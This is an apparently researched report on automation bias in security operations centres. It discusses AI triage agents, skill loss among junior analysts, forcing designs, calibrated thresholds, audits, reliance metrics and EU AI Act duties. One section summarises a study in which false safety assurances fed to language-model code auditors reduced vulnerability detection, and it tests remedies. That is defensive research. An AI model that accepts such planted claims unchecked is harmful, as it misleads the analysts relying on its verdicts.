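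In Swimlane's survey, 24% of respondents said AI had limited their ability to build skills, while 62% said it was helping them do so. Nearly equal shares of the two groups (91% and 92%) reported greater job satisfaction. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* points out that a satisfied analyst might be growing into a senior investigator or just enjoying a lighter workload.

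These are opinions about learning, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own progress. An analyst who solves harder cases with AI may feel more skilled but be unable to solve them without it. Another may miss routine work that had stopped teaching them anything.

There is still good reason to expect some loss. The SOC staff in the 2022 interviews relied on knowledge of each organisation's normal activity, which they built up by working on alerts. Participants in the 2026 interviews said that language models often lack this knowledge, so it is one of the main things a person can add when reviewing an AI's verdict. If AI takes over the routine alerts, new analysts will have fewer chances to acquire it.

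Suppose a junior analyst used to investigate 20 alerts a day, or 5,000 in a working year. If an agent now closes 90% of them, the analyst sees 500 a year and would need ten years to see as many as they used to see in one. Each remaining alert is probably harder and teaches more. But an analyst who sees only these unusual alerts may get a poor idea of what normal looks like.

An analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study compared over-reliance on language models to people forgetting how to read a paper map, and warned of a generation that relies on the models completely. Thurner and colleagues also point out that language models are supposed to help junior staff most, but some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes.

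Security teams also use AI to train staff. A CISO in the same study said that a tool for training new employees had made onboarding much faster, especially in an office with high turnover. An engineer said junior staff asked questions of an AI system that searches the SOC's knowledge database, which left senior staff more time for other work. This probably helps juniors find answers sooner, but it may not help them remember the answers or recognize when one is wrong.

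Bromiley, who teaches for SANS, thinks courses can cover how tools fail and what to verify before acting. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, he says that lectures can't teach students how much to doubt a particular output. They need practice, preferably where mistakes do little harm. For years, junior analysts got some of that practice on the job by handling routine alerts.

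Nearly half of Swimlane's respondents expected the profession to become harder to enter, including 37% who expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10% who expected fewer chances for junior analysts to gain experience.

### What leaders see

In the Swimlane survey, 74% of leaders described their organisation's use of AI as extensive, compared with 49% of practitioners. In the SANS survey, 50% of leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners.

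Neither gap proves that leaders are wrong about their own teams. Swimlane's leaders and practitioners worked at different organisations, and the SANS comparison included only 57 leaders, so chance alone could account for much of its 14-point difference. Still, a CISO who believes a review procedure exists will take more risks with an agent, and the procedure offers no protection if the analysts have never heard of it.

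### Records of real use

Unlike surveys and interviews, chat logs don't depend on memory. Thurner and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one SOC sent to a language model over ten months, or about seven queries per analyst per month. At that rate, most of the analysts' decisions can't have involved the model, so there was little opportunity for over-reliance.

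When an agent reviews every alert, the analyst no longer chooses when to ask for advice. One CISO in Thurner and colleagues' study, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to help triage alerts about "impossible travellers", accounts that log in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The CISO didn't give figures for how often the system was wrong.

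Even a SOC that keeps good figures will struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. If the average time to close an alert falls by 30% after a team adopts an assistant, the team may also have hired two people, switched off a noisy rule or had a quiet quarter. Comparing the team with others that didn't adopt the assistant doesn't solve the problem, because well-funded and well-organised SOCs may adopt new tools first.

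The Swimlane survey also leaves the cause unclear. Among people whose employers had formally redesigned analysts' roles, 71% said AI had significantly raised their satisfaction, compared with 29% of the rest. The redesign may have helped, or well-run organisations may be more likely to redesign roles and to introduce AI carefully.

Alert closing times are especially hard to interpret because they fall both when AI helps analysts investigate faster and when analysts stop investigating and accept its verdicts. To tell these apart, a study of live operations would need an independent check of whether the closed alerts were harmless.

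### When a breach follows a warning

Several different failures can lead to a breach, so a breach does not by itself show that somebody trusted a tool too much or too little.

| Failure | What happened | What an investigator needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored warning | A tool or person raised the alarm and nobody acted | Who received it, whether they read it and why they did nothing |
| False reassurance | A tool or person wrongly said there was no threat | What the analyst checked before accepting this |
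| Missing process | Nobody had the information, authority or duty to respond | What the procedures were and who was responsible |

Some attacks don't fit the table, because they set off no alarm in the first place, as happened at NCSA.

The 2013 attack on the US retailer Target, which Alahmadi and colleagues recount in their introduction, is a well-known example of an ignored warning. Months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system from the security company FireEye. The system detected malware designed to steal customers' card data, and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

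The tool's warning was correct, so this may have been a case of under-reliance. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team might have been sceptical of the alarm, and Target's staff had switched off the function that would have deleted the malware automatically. But many SOCs switch off such functions to avoid disrupting the business, so that choice doesn't show what anyone thought of this alarm. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the staff in Minneapolis distrusted the alarm, were working through a backlog, or misunderstood what Bangalore sent them.

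Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it probably was. If 99 of the last 100 similar alarms were harmless, an analyst who ignored all 100 was right 99 times. An investigator would have to compare the alarm with the others in the queue that day before calling the decision to ignore it careless.

False reassurance is harder to study because it leaves less evidence. Investigators can see in the records that an alarm went unanswered, but when an analyst accepts an agent's wrong verdict, they may see only that a person reviewed the alert and found it harmless. To find automation bias, they would need to know whether the analyst opened the logs, and preferably how other analysts judged the same alert without seeing the verdict.

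Bromiley described a more recent incident to Help Net Security. An attacker got in through a malicious software package and, within minutes, went from exploring the network to moving between machines. Bromiley's team suspected that AI had written the attacker's scripts but had no proof. Afterwards, the defenders wished they'd had an accurate inventory of their software suppliers, real-time logs of outgoing traffic, and tighter limits on what service accounts could reach.

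By this account, the main failure was a missing process, and Bromiley doesn't mention anyone accepting a wrong verdict. Speed would have been a problem even for a team that judged every alert correctly. Respondents to Prophet Security's survey reported an average investigation time of 75 minutes, while this attacker was moving between machines within minutes.

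## Which design choices keep human judgement effective?

When analysts in Bono's phishing trial could see the agent's verdict, they missed far more of the attacks it had wrongly cleared. A designer could hide the verdict until the analyst has judged the email, or make the verdict easier to check. A CISO can also change which cases reach an analyst. Researchers have tested few of these changes on security analysts, so much of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as planning meals and solving mazes.

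### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people who are about to accept an answer automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to name another possible diagnosis before accepting the first. In a SOC, the screen could show the evidence first, then reveal the agent's verdict only after the analyst has entered their own.

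*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button, depending on the design. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

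| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better on the cases the AI got wrong. Forcing left overall accuracy about the same. Since the forcing group did better when the AI was wrong, it must have done slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%, calculated from the table). If that loss is real, it matters more in a SOC, where a good agent is wrong far less than a quarter of the time.

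The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than seeing the AI immediately, but no more mentally demanding.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs tested there failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

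In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 people write answers to questions about a company document with help from a language model. One forcing design asked them to draft their own answer first. Forcing improved the answers overall but didn't reliably offset the model's fabrications. People often kept their own correct answer and added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Similarly, a security analyst might correctly note in a ticket that a login came from an unknown laptop, then paste in an AI summary stating that nothing was unusual.

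Deciding before seeing the AI's output also doesn't always stop people from changing a correct answer. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists first judged every image alone, but some switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation could help an analyst notice a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) asked about 100 people per condition to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants.

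People working alone were 82% accurate on the beer reviews, and seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve results further on any of the three tasks. Explaining only the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the admission test when it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the arguments for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. This design offers no counter-argument when the AI is confident but wrong. If an agent wrongly closed an alert with 99% confidence, the analyst would see only reasons to agree.

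*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people check an explanation when doing so is worth the effort. The study used mazes with four possible exits. An AI named the correct exit 80% of the time and, for some participants, highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Checking a highlighted route through a large maze is much easier than solving the maze, but a small maze is easy to solve without help. Other participants got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which are harder to check.

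*AI Watchdog* reports that across the five maze studies (731 people in total), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the maze. This also helps explain the results for the reviews, where people had to read the whole text to check the highlighted words. But the maze explanations always exposed the AI's errors, whereas a language model's account of an alert may leave out the fact that contradicts it.

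In a SOC, linking each claim to the log entry behind it makes the claim easier to check. If an agent says that the user was travelling, the analyst should be able to open the booking and see the dates in a few seconds. An explanation without links is harder to check, and adding more text may not help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI, whether they saw the analyses one at a time or all at once.

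In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 about what they wanted from explanations. During triage, they wanted a short reason for the alert, the evidence and the next step. Many also wanted local context, such as whether the user had opened the file before, and a timeline linking the alert to others. More detail should be available on request, especially for senior analysts. Those who write reports wanted a record of which model produced the explanation and when.

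These are sensible requests, but the same analysts were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One said that extra information with only 60% accuracy would still save time in about 60% of cases. This ignores the other 40%, which could include a missed attack. A vendor that designed explanations only to please analysts could therefore increase over-reliance.

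### Confidence and the cost of a mistake

Showing the AI's confidence can help people decide when to rely on its suggestions. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a comparison of interfaces outside security, found that people relied on correct suggestions more and incorrect ones less when they could see the confidence level. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a similar result for estimating house prices.

An analyst who sees that an alert has a 12% chance of being an attack still has to decide whether to escalate it. The answer depends on how much worse it is to miss an attack than to investigate a harmless alert. If p is the chance of an attack, closing the alert has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and escalating it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The two are equal at:

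threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) assume that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

1 / (1 + 10) = 0.0909, or about 9.1%

If an alert has a 12% chance of being malicious and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, closing the alert has an expected loss of 0.12 × 10 = 1.2, and escalating it has an expected loss of 0.88 × 1 = 0.88. The analyst should therefore escalate, even though the alert is probably harmless. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the threshold for escalating would be about 1%.

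The threshold works only with calibrated probabilities. The miscalibrated classifier in an earlier section gave a score of 90% to alerts that had only an 8% chance of being malicious. With costs of ten to one, those alerts fall just below the threshold, but an analyst who trusted the 90% score would escalate them all.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public network-traffic dataset with two standard machine-learning classifiers. They had no human participants and used a 70% cut-off to represent analysts who escalate only when the raw score is high.

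| Escalate at | Logistic regression: missed attacks | False alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The improvement is large but unsurprising, since a lower threshold catches more attacks and the researchers count each miss as ten false alarms. The data also contain a far higher proportion of attacks than most alert queues. At least 64% of the alerts that the random forest escalated at the low threshold must have been attacks (calculated from the table). A SOC where 1% of alerts are malicious would get many more false alarms for each attack it caught.

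Another safety rule is meant to escalate uncertain alerts that fall below the 9.1% threshold. It defines "uncertain" as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every uncertain alert is already above the threshold and the rule never changes a decision.

The simulation also can't show whether analysts would follow the threshold. An analyst who sees only "12%" may feel foolish escalating the alert, so the screen should probably show "12%, escalate above 9%". Chowdhury and Tanvir planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but had not run it.

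A fixed threshold also depends on the team having time to review every alert above it. When the queue is full, each false alarm uses an analyst's paid time and also delays the investigation of a real attack.

### Dividing the work by stakes and reversibility

Some verdicts need much more human attention than others. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. A security operations centre (SOC) would choose a level for each task based on its complexity and risk and how much staff trust the AI. The paper illustrates the framework with a language-model assistant in a simulated SOC. This shows how such a division of work could operate, but not whether it would prevent more attacks than a different division.

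The table below applies the same idea to individual actions. The allocations are suggestions.

| Action | Damage if the AI is wrong | Can the team undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock an office worker's account | Small | Yes, and the user will complain | AI |
| Close an alert about an office laptop | Usually small | Only if someone notices | AI, with random audits |
| Close an alert about the payroll server | Large | Only if someone notices | Analyst, before seeing the AI's verdict |
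| Disconnect the payroll server | Large | Yes, after some disruption | Analyst, on the AI's advice |
| Erase a server | Large | Only with working backups | Two people |

The categories should come from the organisation's own list of important systems. If the AI's severity rating determined which alerts a person reviewed, an attack that the AI underrated would get the least careful review.

This division also suits the analysts surveyed by Tilbury and Flowerday, who preferred either to do a task themselves or to automate it fully. But maintaining the division takes effort, because someone has to notice when a test server starts to hold real customer data.

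### Random audits and second reviewers

A random audit gives every case that an AI closes by itself some chance of human review, including emails that no one would read under Bono's proposal to review only flagged ones.

If an agent closes 10,000 alerts a month and an analyst audits a random 300 of them at 15 minutes each, the audits take 75 hours. Even if the analyst finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% range), or 100 missed attacks a month. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 audits and 750 hours. Small audits can therefore detect a large rise in an agent's error rate but can't confirm that the rate is close to zero.

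Random selection is also harder for attackers to exploit than a fixed rule about which alerts people read. If an attack sets off 20 alerts that the agent closes, and the team audits a random 3% of closed alerts, a person has a 46% chance of seeing at least one. If the auditor recognises 60% of real attacks, the chance of catching this attack is about 30%.

Auditors should judge the case before they see the agent's verdict. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Two reviewers who had seen the verdict would together catch only 79%, even if their mistakes were completely independent, because each would miss 46%:

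1 − 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.79

One reviewer who hasn't seen the verdict may therefore be more useful than two who have, although that reviewer would also raise more false alarms. A second reviewer makes most sense for the few actions that are damaging and hard to undo. These calculations are based on one trial of phishing emails.

### Can a second AI check the first?

A second AI would cost much less than a second analyst and could review every case. If two AIs each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same attacks, the second won't catch any more. Two models might well make the same mistakes, since they may have been trained on similar data and will be using the same incomplete logs. The second may also accept the first's conclusion without checking it.

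Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this last problem in language models that look for vulnerabilities in code. They used 916 C or C++ functions, each in a vulnerable and a patched version. The models received notes from a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without running it. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that a necessary safety check was present, or a false alarm that it was missing. Eleven model configurations from four companies carried out 16,572 audits.

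One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when it had true notes and 64% when it had false assurances about the same operations. False alarms instead raised its accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

In later tests of seven more models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any. Similarly, the agent's wrong all-clears misled Bono's analysts much more than its wrong warnings did.

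The DeepSeek model could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to, but during the audits it mostly didn't check. In a separate task that consisted only of checking claims, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms.

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. Rewording assurances as claims to verify worked very well at first, but not on new code. The most successful method checked each claim against the code in a separate request, then showed the model which claims the code contradicted.

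| Remedy | Vulnerable functions found despite false assurances |
|---|---|
| Reworded notes, first test | 64% → 82% |
| Reworded notes, new code | 38% → 45% (not significant) |
| Separate check, DeepSeek model | 54% → 66% |
| Separate check, Alibaba model | 78% → 84% (not significant) |

They also had the model reach a verdict before it saw the notes, much as Buçinca and colleagues did with people. This helped it use true notes but did little to stop false assurances from misleading it.

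The results don't carry over directly to SOC alerts. The models analysed single functions in isolation, and the notes came from a tool the researchers built. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the seven added later ran with their reasoning mode off. But Liu and Gao cite a closer parallel, a study by Shahriar and colleagues in which labelling code as safe or vulnerable according to an earlier automated analysis influenced all eight models tested.

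A second AI is therefore not an independent check if it starts from the first one's conclusion. It should get the original logs without the verdict, or check each of the first agent's claims separately. The separate check in Liu and Gao's study doubled the number of requests to the model, but the extra requests are still likely to cost less than an analyst's time. A separate check can't supply facts that neither AI has, such as whether an administrator meant to work on Sunday.

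### One alert, step by step

The screen below combines several of these designs. In this invented case, a new administrator account has appeared on the payroll server.

| Step | What appears on the screen | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | An existing administrator's login created the account at 02:10 on Sunday. Remote-access logs are missing from 01:00 to 03:00. | Conjecture |
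| 2. Provisional judgement | The analyst enters "suspicious, 60% sure" and asks why anyone was working at that hour. | Mixed results outside security |
| 3. AI verdict | "Probably harmless, 4% chance of an attack." For: a maintenance ticket approves the account. Against: the ticket dates from 02:25, after the account appeared. Both claims link to their source. | Maze studies support easy checking; counter-arguments reduced agreement in the review tasks but did not improve accuracy |
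| 4. Recorded decision | The analyst disables the account, phones the administrator and records the ticket's time as the deciding fact. | Conjecture |

A 4% chance of an attack on the payroll server is well above any sensible threshold for closing the alert, so the screen should recommend investigating even if the AI is right that the account is probably harmless.

The third step depends on the AI reporting evidence against its own verdict. An AI that had overlooked the time on the ticket couldn't list it, and might report a trivial doubt instead. An analyst who looked at the raw evidence first is more likely to notice the omission, although this too is conjecture.

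*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a similar sequence to study how people respond to several AI advisers. Participants make a prediction, see the advice and then make a final decision, so the researchers can tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. A SOC could check this for its analysts by saving both judgements. A later reviewer could also see from the record why the analyst acted, as with the answers in an SSVC tree. However, analysts under pressure might start entering "unsure" every time, which would make the second step useless.

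### Does the extra work cost too much?

Every additional step slows analysts down, and tired analysts may click through it without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse. If a team reviews 200 alerts a day and a step adds two minutes to each, that step takes 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, most of one analyst's shift. The delay also gives an attacker who moves between machines within minutes more time to spread.

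The usual reply is to use the extra steps only for cases where a mistake would do serious harm. If ten of the 200 alerts concern important systems, the extra work falls to 20 minutes a day. In an emergency, the analyst can first take an action that is easy to undo, such as disabling the account, and fill in the form afterwards.

This keeps the extra time manageable, but a team can't always tell in advance which cases will turn out to be serious. An attacker may start on an unimportant laptop because nobody watches it closely, and then use it to reach the payroll server. The team could also send a few randomly chosen laptop alerts through the full screen each day. Ten would add another 20 minutes and could count towards the random audit.

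## How can a security leader tell whether human review works?

A CISO who adds review steps needs to know whether analysts now catch more of the AI's mistakes. Three common figures don't measure this, because a team can calculate them without knowing whether any decision was right. They are the automation rate (the share of cases that software handles without a person), the closing time (how long a case stays open) and the override rate (the share of the AI's recommendations that analysts reject).

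In CyberScoop's *Why judgment is emerging as cybersecurity's defining skill*, Dimitrios Bougioukas of the training company Hack The Box argues that a CISO learns very little from a 90% automation rate, and that the important cases are the 10% where a person stepped in. The other 90% also matter, because they include any attack that the software closed by mistake. Faster closing times aren't good evidence that review works, because analysts also close cases faster when they skip checks.

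The override rate looks more promising because it measures how often analysts disagree with the AI. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, each "harmless" or "malicious", and 50 are wrong. Analysts override 50 of the 1,000.

| Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 5 | 45 | 91% |
| 0 | 50 | 90% |

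The override rate is 5% in every row. The agent alone would be 95% accurate, so the analysts improve on it only if more than half of their overrides are right. If they overrode 50 recommendations at random, they would correct two or three wrong ones and end up about 90.5% accurate. The random case matters because, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note, studies show that people often can't tell correct advice from wrong advice.

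Cybersecurity360, an Italian publication, recommends counting how often analysts contradict their tools. If a tool makes 50 mistakes and the team never contradicts it, the team has a problem, but a higher count could mean either better or worse decisions.

### Two measures of reliance

A security leader can learn more from two separate rates:

- acceptance of correct advice = correct recommendations accepted / all correct recommendations
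- correction of wrong advice = wrong recommendations corrected / all wrong recommendations

In the last row of the table, analysts accept 900 of the 950 correct recommendations (95%) but correct none of the 50 wrong ones (0%). A low acceptance rate for correct recommendations means under-reliance, and a low correction rate for wrong ones means over-reliance. A SOC should also calculate the correction rate separately for wrong all-clears and wrong warnings, because a missed attack usually does more harm than a wasted investigation.

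The team has to agree on what counts as an AI error. Bougioukas describes an AI that recommended disabling an account because of unusual activity at 3 a.m. An analyst noticed that the same activity occurred every quarter, when the company closed its accounts. The AI was right that the activity was unusual, but following its advice would have stopped financial settlement midway. For written output, Ashktorab and colleagues point out that people may keep an AI's text, edit it or delete parts of it, so the team also needs a rule for how to count cases where an analyst accepts the verdict but removes a false sentence from the summary.

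Combining the two rates can hide over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the explanations didn't help them catch more errors.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, identify a weakness in the pair of rates. An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake without the AI. Their own measures therefore require people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards:

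- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to the correct advice / times the first decision was wrong and the advice was right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept a correct decision / times the first decision was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose analysts see 50 wrong verdicts from the agent and correct 30. Before they saw the verdicts, they had judged 40 of the 50 cases correctly, so they abandoned ten correct judgements. RSR is 30/40, or 75%. They would have missed the other ten errors anyway. Presenting the verdict differently might help analysts keep the correct judgements they abandoned, but they need better evidence or training for the ten cases they never had right.

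Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while the drop in RSR from 72% to 69% was not significant. The researchers conclude that people were not simply following the AI more often. This is plausible, but the RAIR result was borderline (p = 0.05), and participants working alone were right only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

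The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only the features behind the AI's answer, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A manager who looked only at RAIR would have concluded that the examples helped.

Asking analysts how much they rely on a tool is a poor substitute for observing what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated trust in an AI and how often they followed its advice, so stated trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

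### Seeded errors and blind re-review

Both rates depend on knowing which recommendations were wrong. A team can find out by planting errors or reinvestigating a sample of closed cases.

A SOC can seed errors much as Bono did, by attaching a "harmless" verdict to a past attack that the team has fully investigated. CyberScoop and Cybersecurity360 recommend such tests, but neither gives results from a SOC that has run them.

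In a blind re-review, a second analyst judges a closed case without seeing the agent's verdict or the first analyst's decision. If the two disagree, a third person investigates until there is a clear answer. The team shouldn't count every disagreement as the first analyst's mistake, because the second analyst makes mistakes too.

Re-review can find the agent's real mistakes, but finding enough of them takes a lot of work. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about three wrong ones, which is far too few to estimate how many errors analysts correct. Seeded errors are better for that. Re-review works well for overrides because there are fewer of them. In the earlier example, a team could re-examine all 50 and find out whether more than half were right.

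### What does catching 30 out of 50 show?

If analysts catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, their measured correction rate is 60%. A different 50 errors might have given a different result. With p as the share caught, n as the number of seeded errors and z as 1.96, a standard formula for a 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.6 and n = 50, this gives a range of about 46% to 72%, so the team's true catch rate for such errors might be below half or close to three-quarters.

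If the team catches 35 of 50 seeded errors the next quarter, the CISO can't yet conclude that the team has improved. The measured rate has risen by ten points, but the true change could be from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 29. Estimating a single rate to within five points either way would take roughly 370 seeded errors.

These numbers are even less suitable for ranking individuals. If ten analysts each see five seeded errors, an analyst who catches 60% of errors in the long run has about a one in three chance of catching two or fewer. The interval also assumes the errors are independent. Fifty versions of the same fake invoice would mostly test whether analysts recognise that invoice.

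### Running tests in a live queue

A seeded error in a live queue can cause real harm. An analyst might shut down a working server in response to an invented attack, or dismiss a real attack because it looks like a test. A few precautions would reduce these risks:

- Use past attacks or decoy machines, and never change the verdict on a live attack.
- Have a coordinator who knows which cases are tests and can stop any action that would affect real systems.
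- Tell analysts to treat every case as real until the coordinator confirms otherwise.
- Remove the false verdicts from the records afterwards, so that nobody uses them to train a model or investigate a later case.

Reviewing fifty seeded errors at 15 minutes each also takes 12.5 hours of analysts' time. A busy team could run the test in a separate practice queue, but analysts would know that none of the cases were real.

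Making the tests realistic is harder than making them safe. Past attacks that the agent caught may be too easy to spot, which was also a weakness of Bono's trial. Attacks the agent missed are better material. The red team can also harmlessly imitate an attack, which leaves matching logs for an analyst to find.

Analysts should know that the SOC runs these tests, because secret tests could damage their trust in managers. They don't need to know when a test is running or which cases it includes. Even so, the tests may make them more careful. If an agent makes ten real mistakes in 10,000 verdicts, adding 50 seeded errors makes mistakes six times as common, so analysts might keep looking for them. That is good for security, but analysts may catch a smaller share of errors after the tests stop.

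Neither method covers attacks that nobody knows how to recognise. The team can plant only errors it has thought of, and a second reviewer with the same incomplete logs may miss the same attack. Attacks that set off no alert never enter the queue. When an outside warning or a later investigation reveals a missed attack, the team should check any related alerts it closed to find out what the reviewer saw.

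### Targets and blame

An analyst may know that a check is worthwhile and still skip it to meet a target. Suppose accepting an agent's verdict takes two minutes and checking it properly takes 15. In an eight-hour shift, an analyst with a target of 100 alerts has time to check 21 of them. If the target rises to 200, the analyst has time to check only six. Cybersecurity360 points out that bonuses for fast closure directly reward automation bias.

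Bougioukas suggests looking at how long analysts take to approve recommendations, because a long run of near-instant approvals may mean that nobody is reviewing them. Such a run is a good reason to look closer, but approval time would make a poor target because analysts could leave a case open before approving it. A target for overrides would encourage analysts to reject good advice, and a bonus for catching seeded errors would encourage them to learn what the tests look like. It is probably safest to use these measurements to decide which tools and procedures need changing, without tying them to anyone's pay.

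Unclear responsibility also affects how much analysts rely on the AI. An analyst who wrongly overrides the AI is clearly responsible for the decision, but one who accepts the AI's mistake can say that the dashboard was green, an excuse that Cybersecurity360 expects to hear after an incident. Following the AI is therefore safer for the analyst, even when overriding it would be better for the organisation. Blaming analysts for every missed attack would instead lead them to escalate everything to protect themselves.

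An organisation can reduce both pressures by agreeing in advance who is responsible for what. The CISO could answer for letting an agent close laptop alerts without review, and the analyst for carrying out the agreed checks on other alerts. This only works if the record shows what the analyst could see at the time. In *The importance of visibility about the decisions AI is making*, Knight, who runs the security services provider Talion Cyber Security, suggests recording every override and reversal, then picking an old case and testing whether the team can reconstruct how it reached the decision.

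### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act names automation bias in its rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier of such a system must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, to override that output, and to stop the system.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't set a minimum correction rate or require anyone to test reviewers with seeded errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a SOC, context includes queue length and closing targets, which the provider doesn't control.

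The duty doesn't apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and employment. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

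Ordinary SOC tools probably won't be high-risk under the EU AI Act. The closest category in Annex III is safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, but Recital 55 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI that monitors a power grid's networks for intrusions and alerts security staff as an example of a system that is out of scope. The page refers readers to draft guidelines, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as non-binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

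A tool that does more than cybersecurity could still qualify as a safety component, which under the amended definition includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An agent that could shut down substations by itself might meet that definition. The Commission's examples leave the boundary unclear, because a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid shutdowns is in scope, but one that flags anomalies for a human operator to check is not. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

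Article 4 does cover ordinary SOC tools. It requires organisations that supply or use any AI system to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account how those staff will use the system. Training analysts to recognise automation bias would be an obvious measure, although Article 4 doesn't require organisations to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

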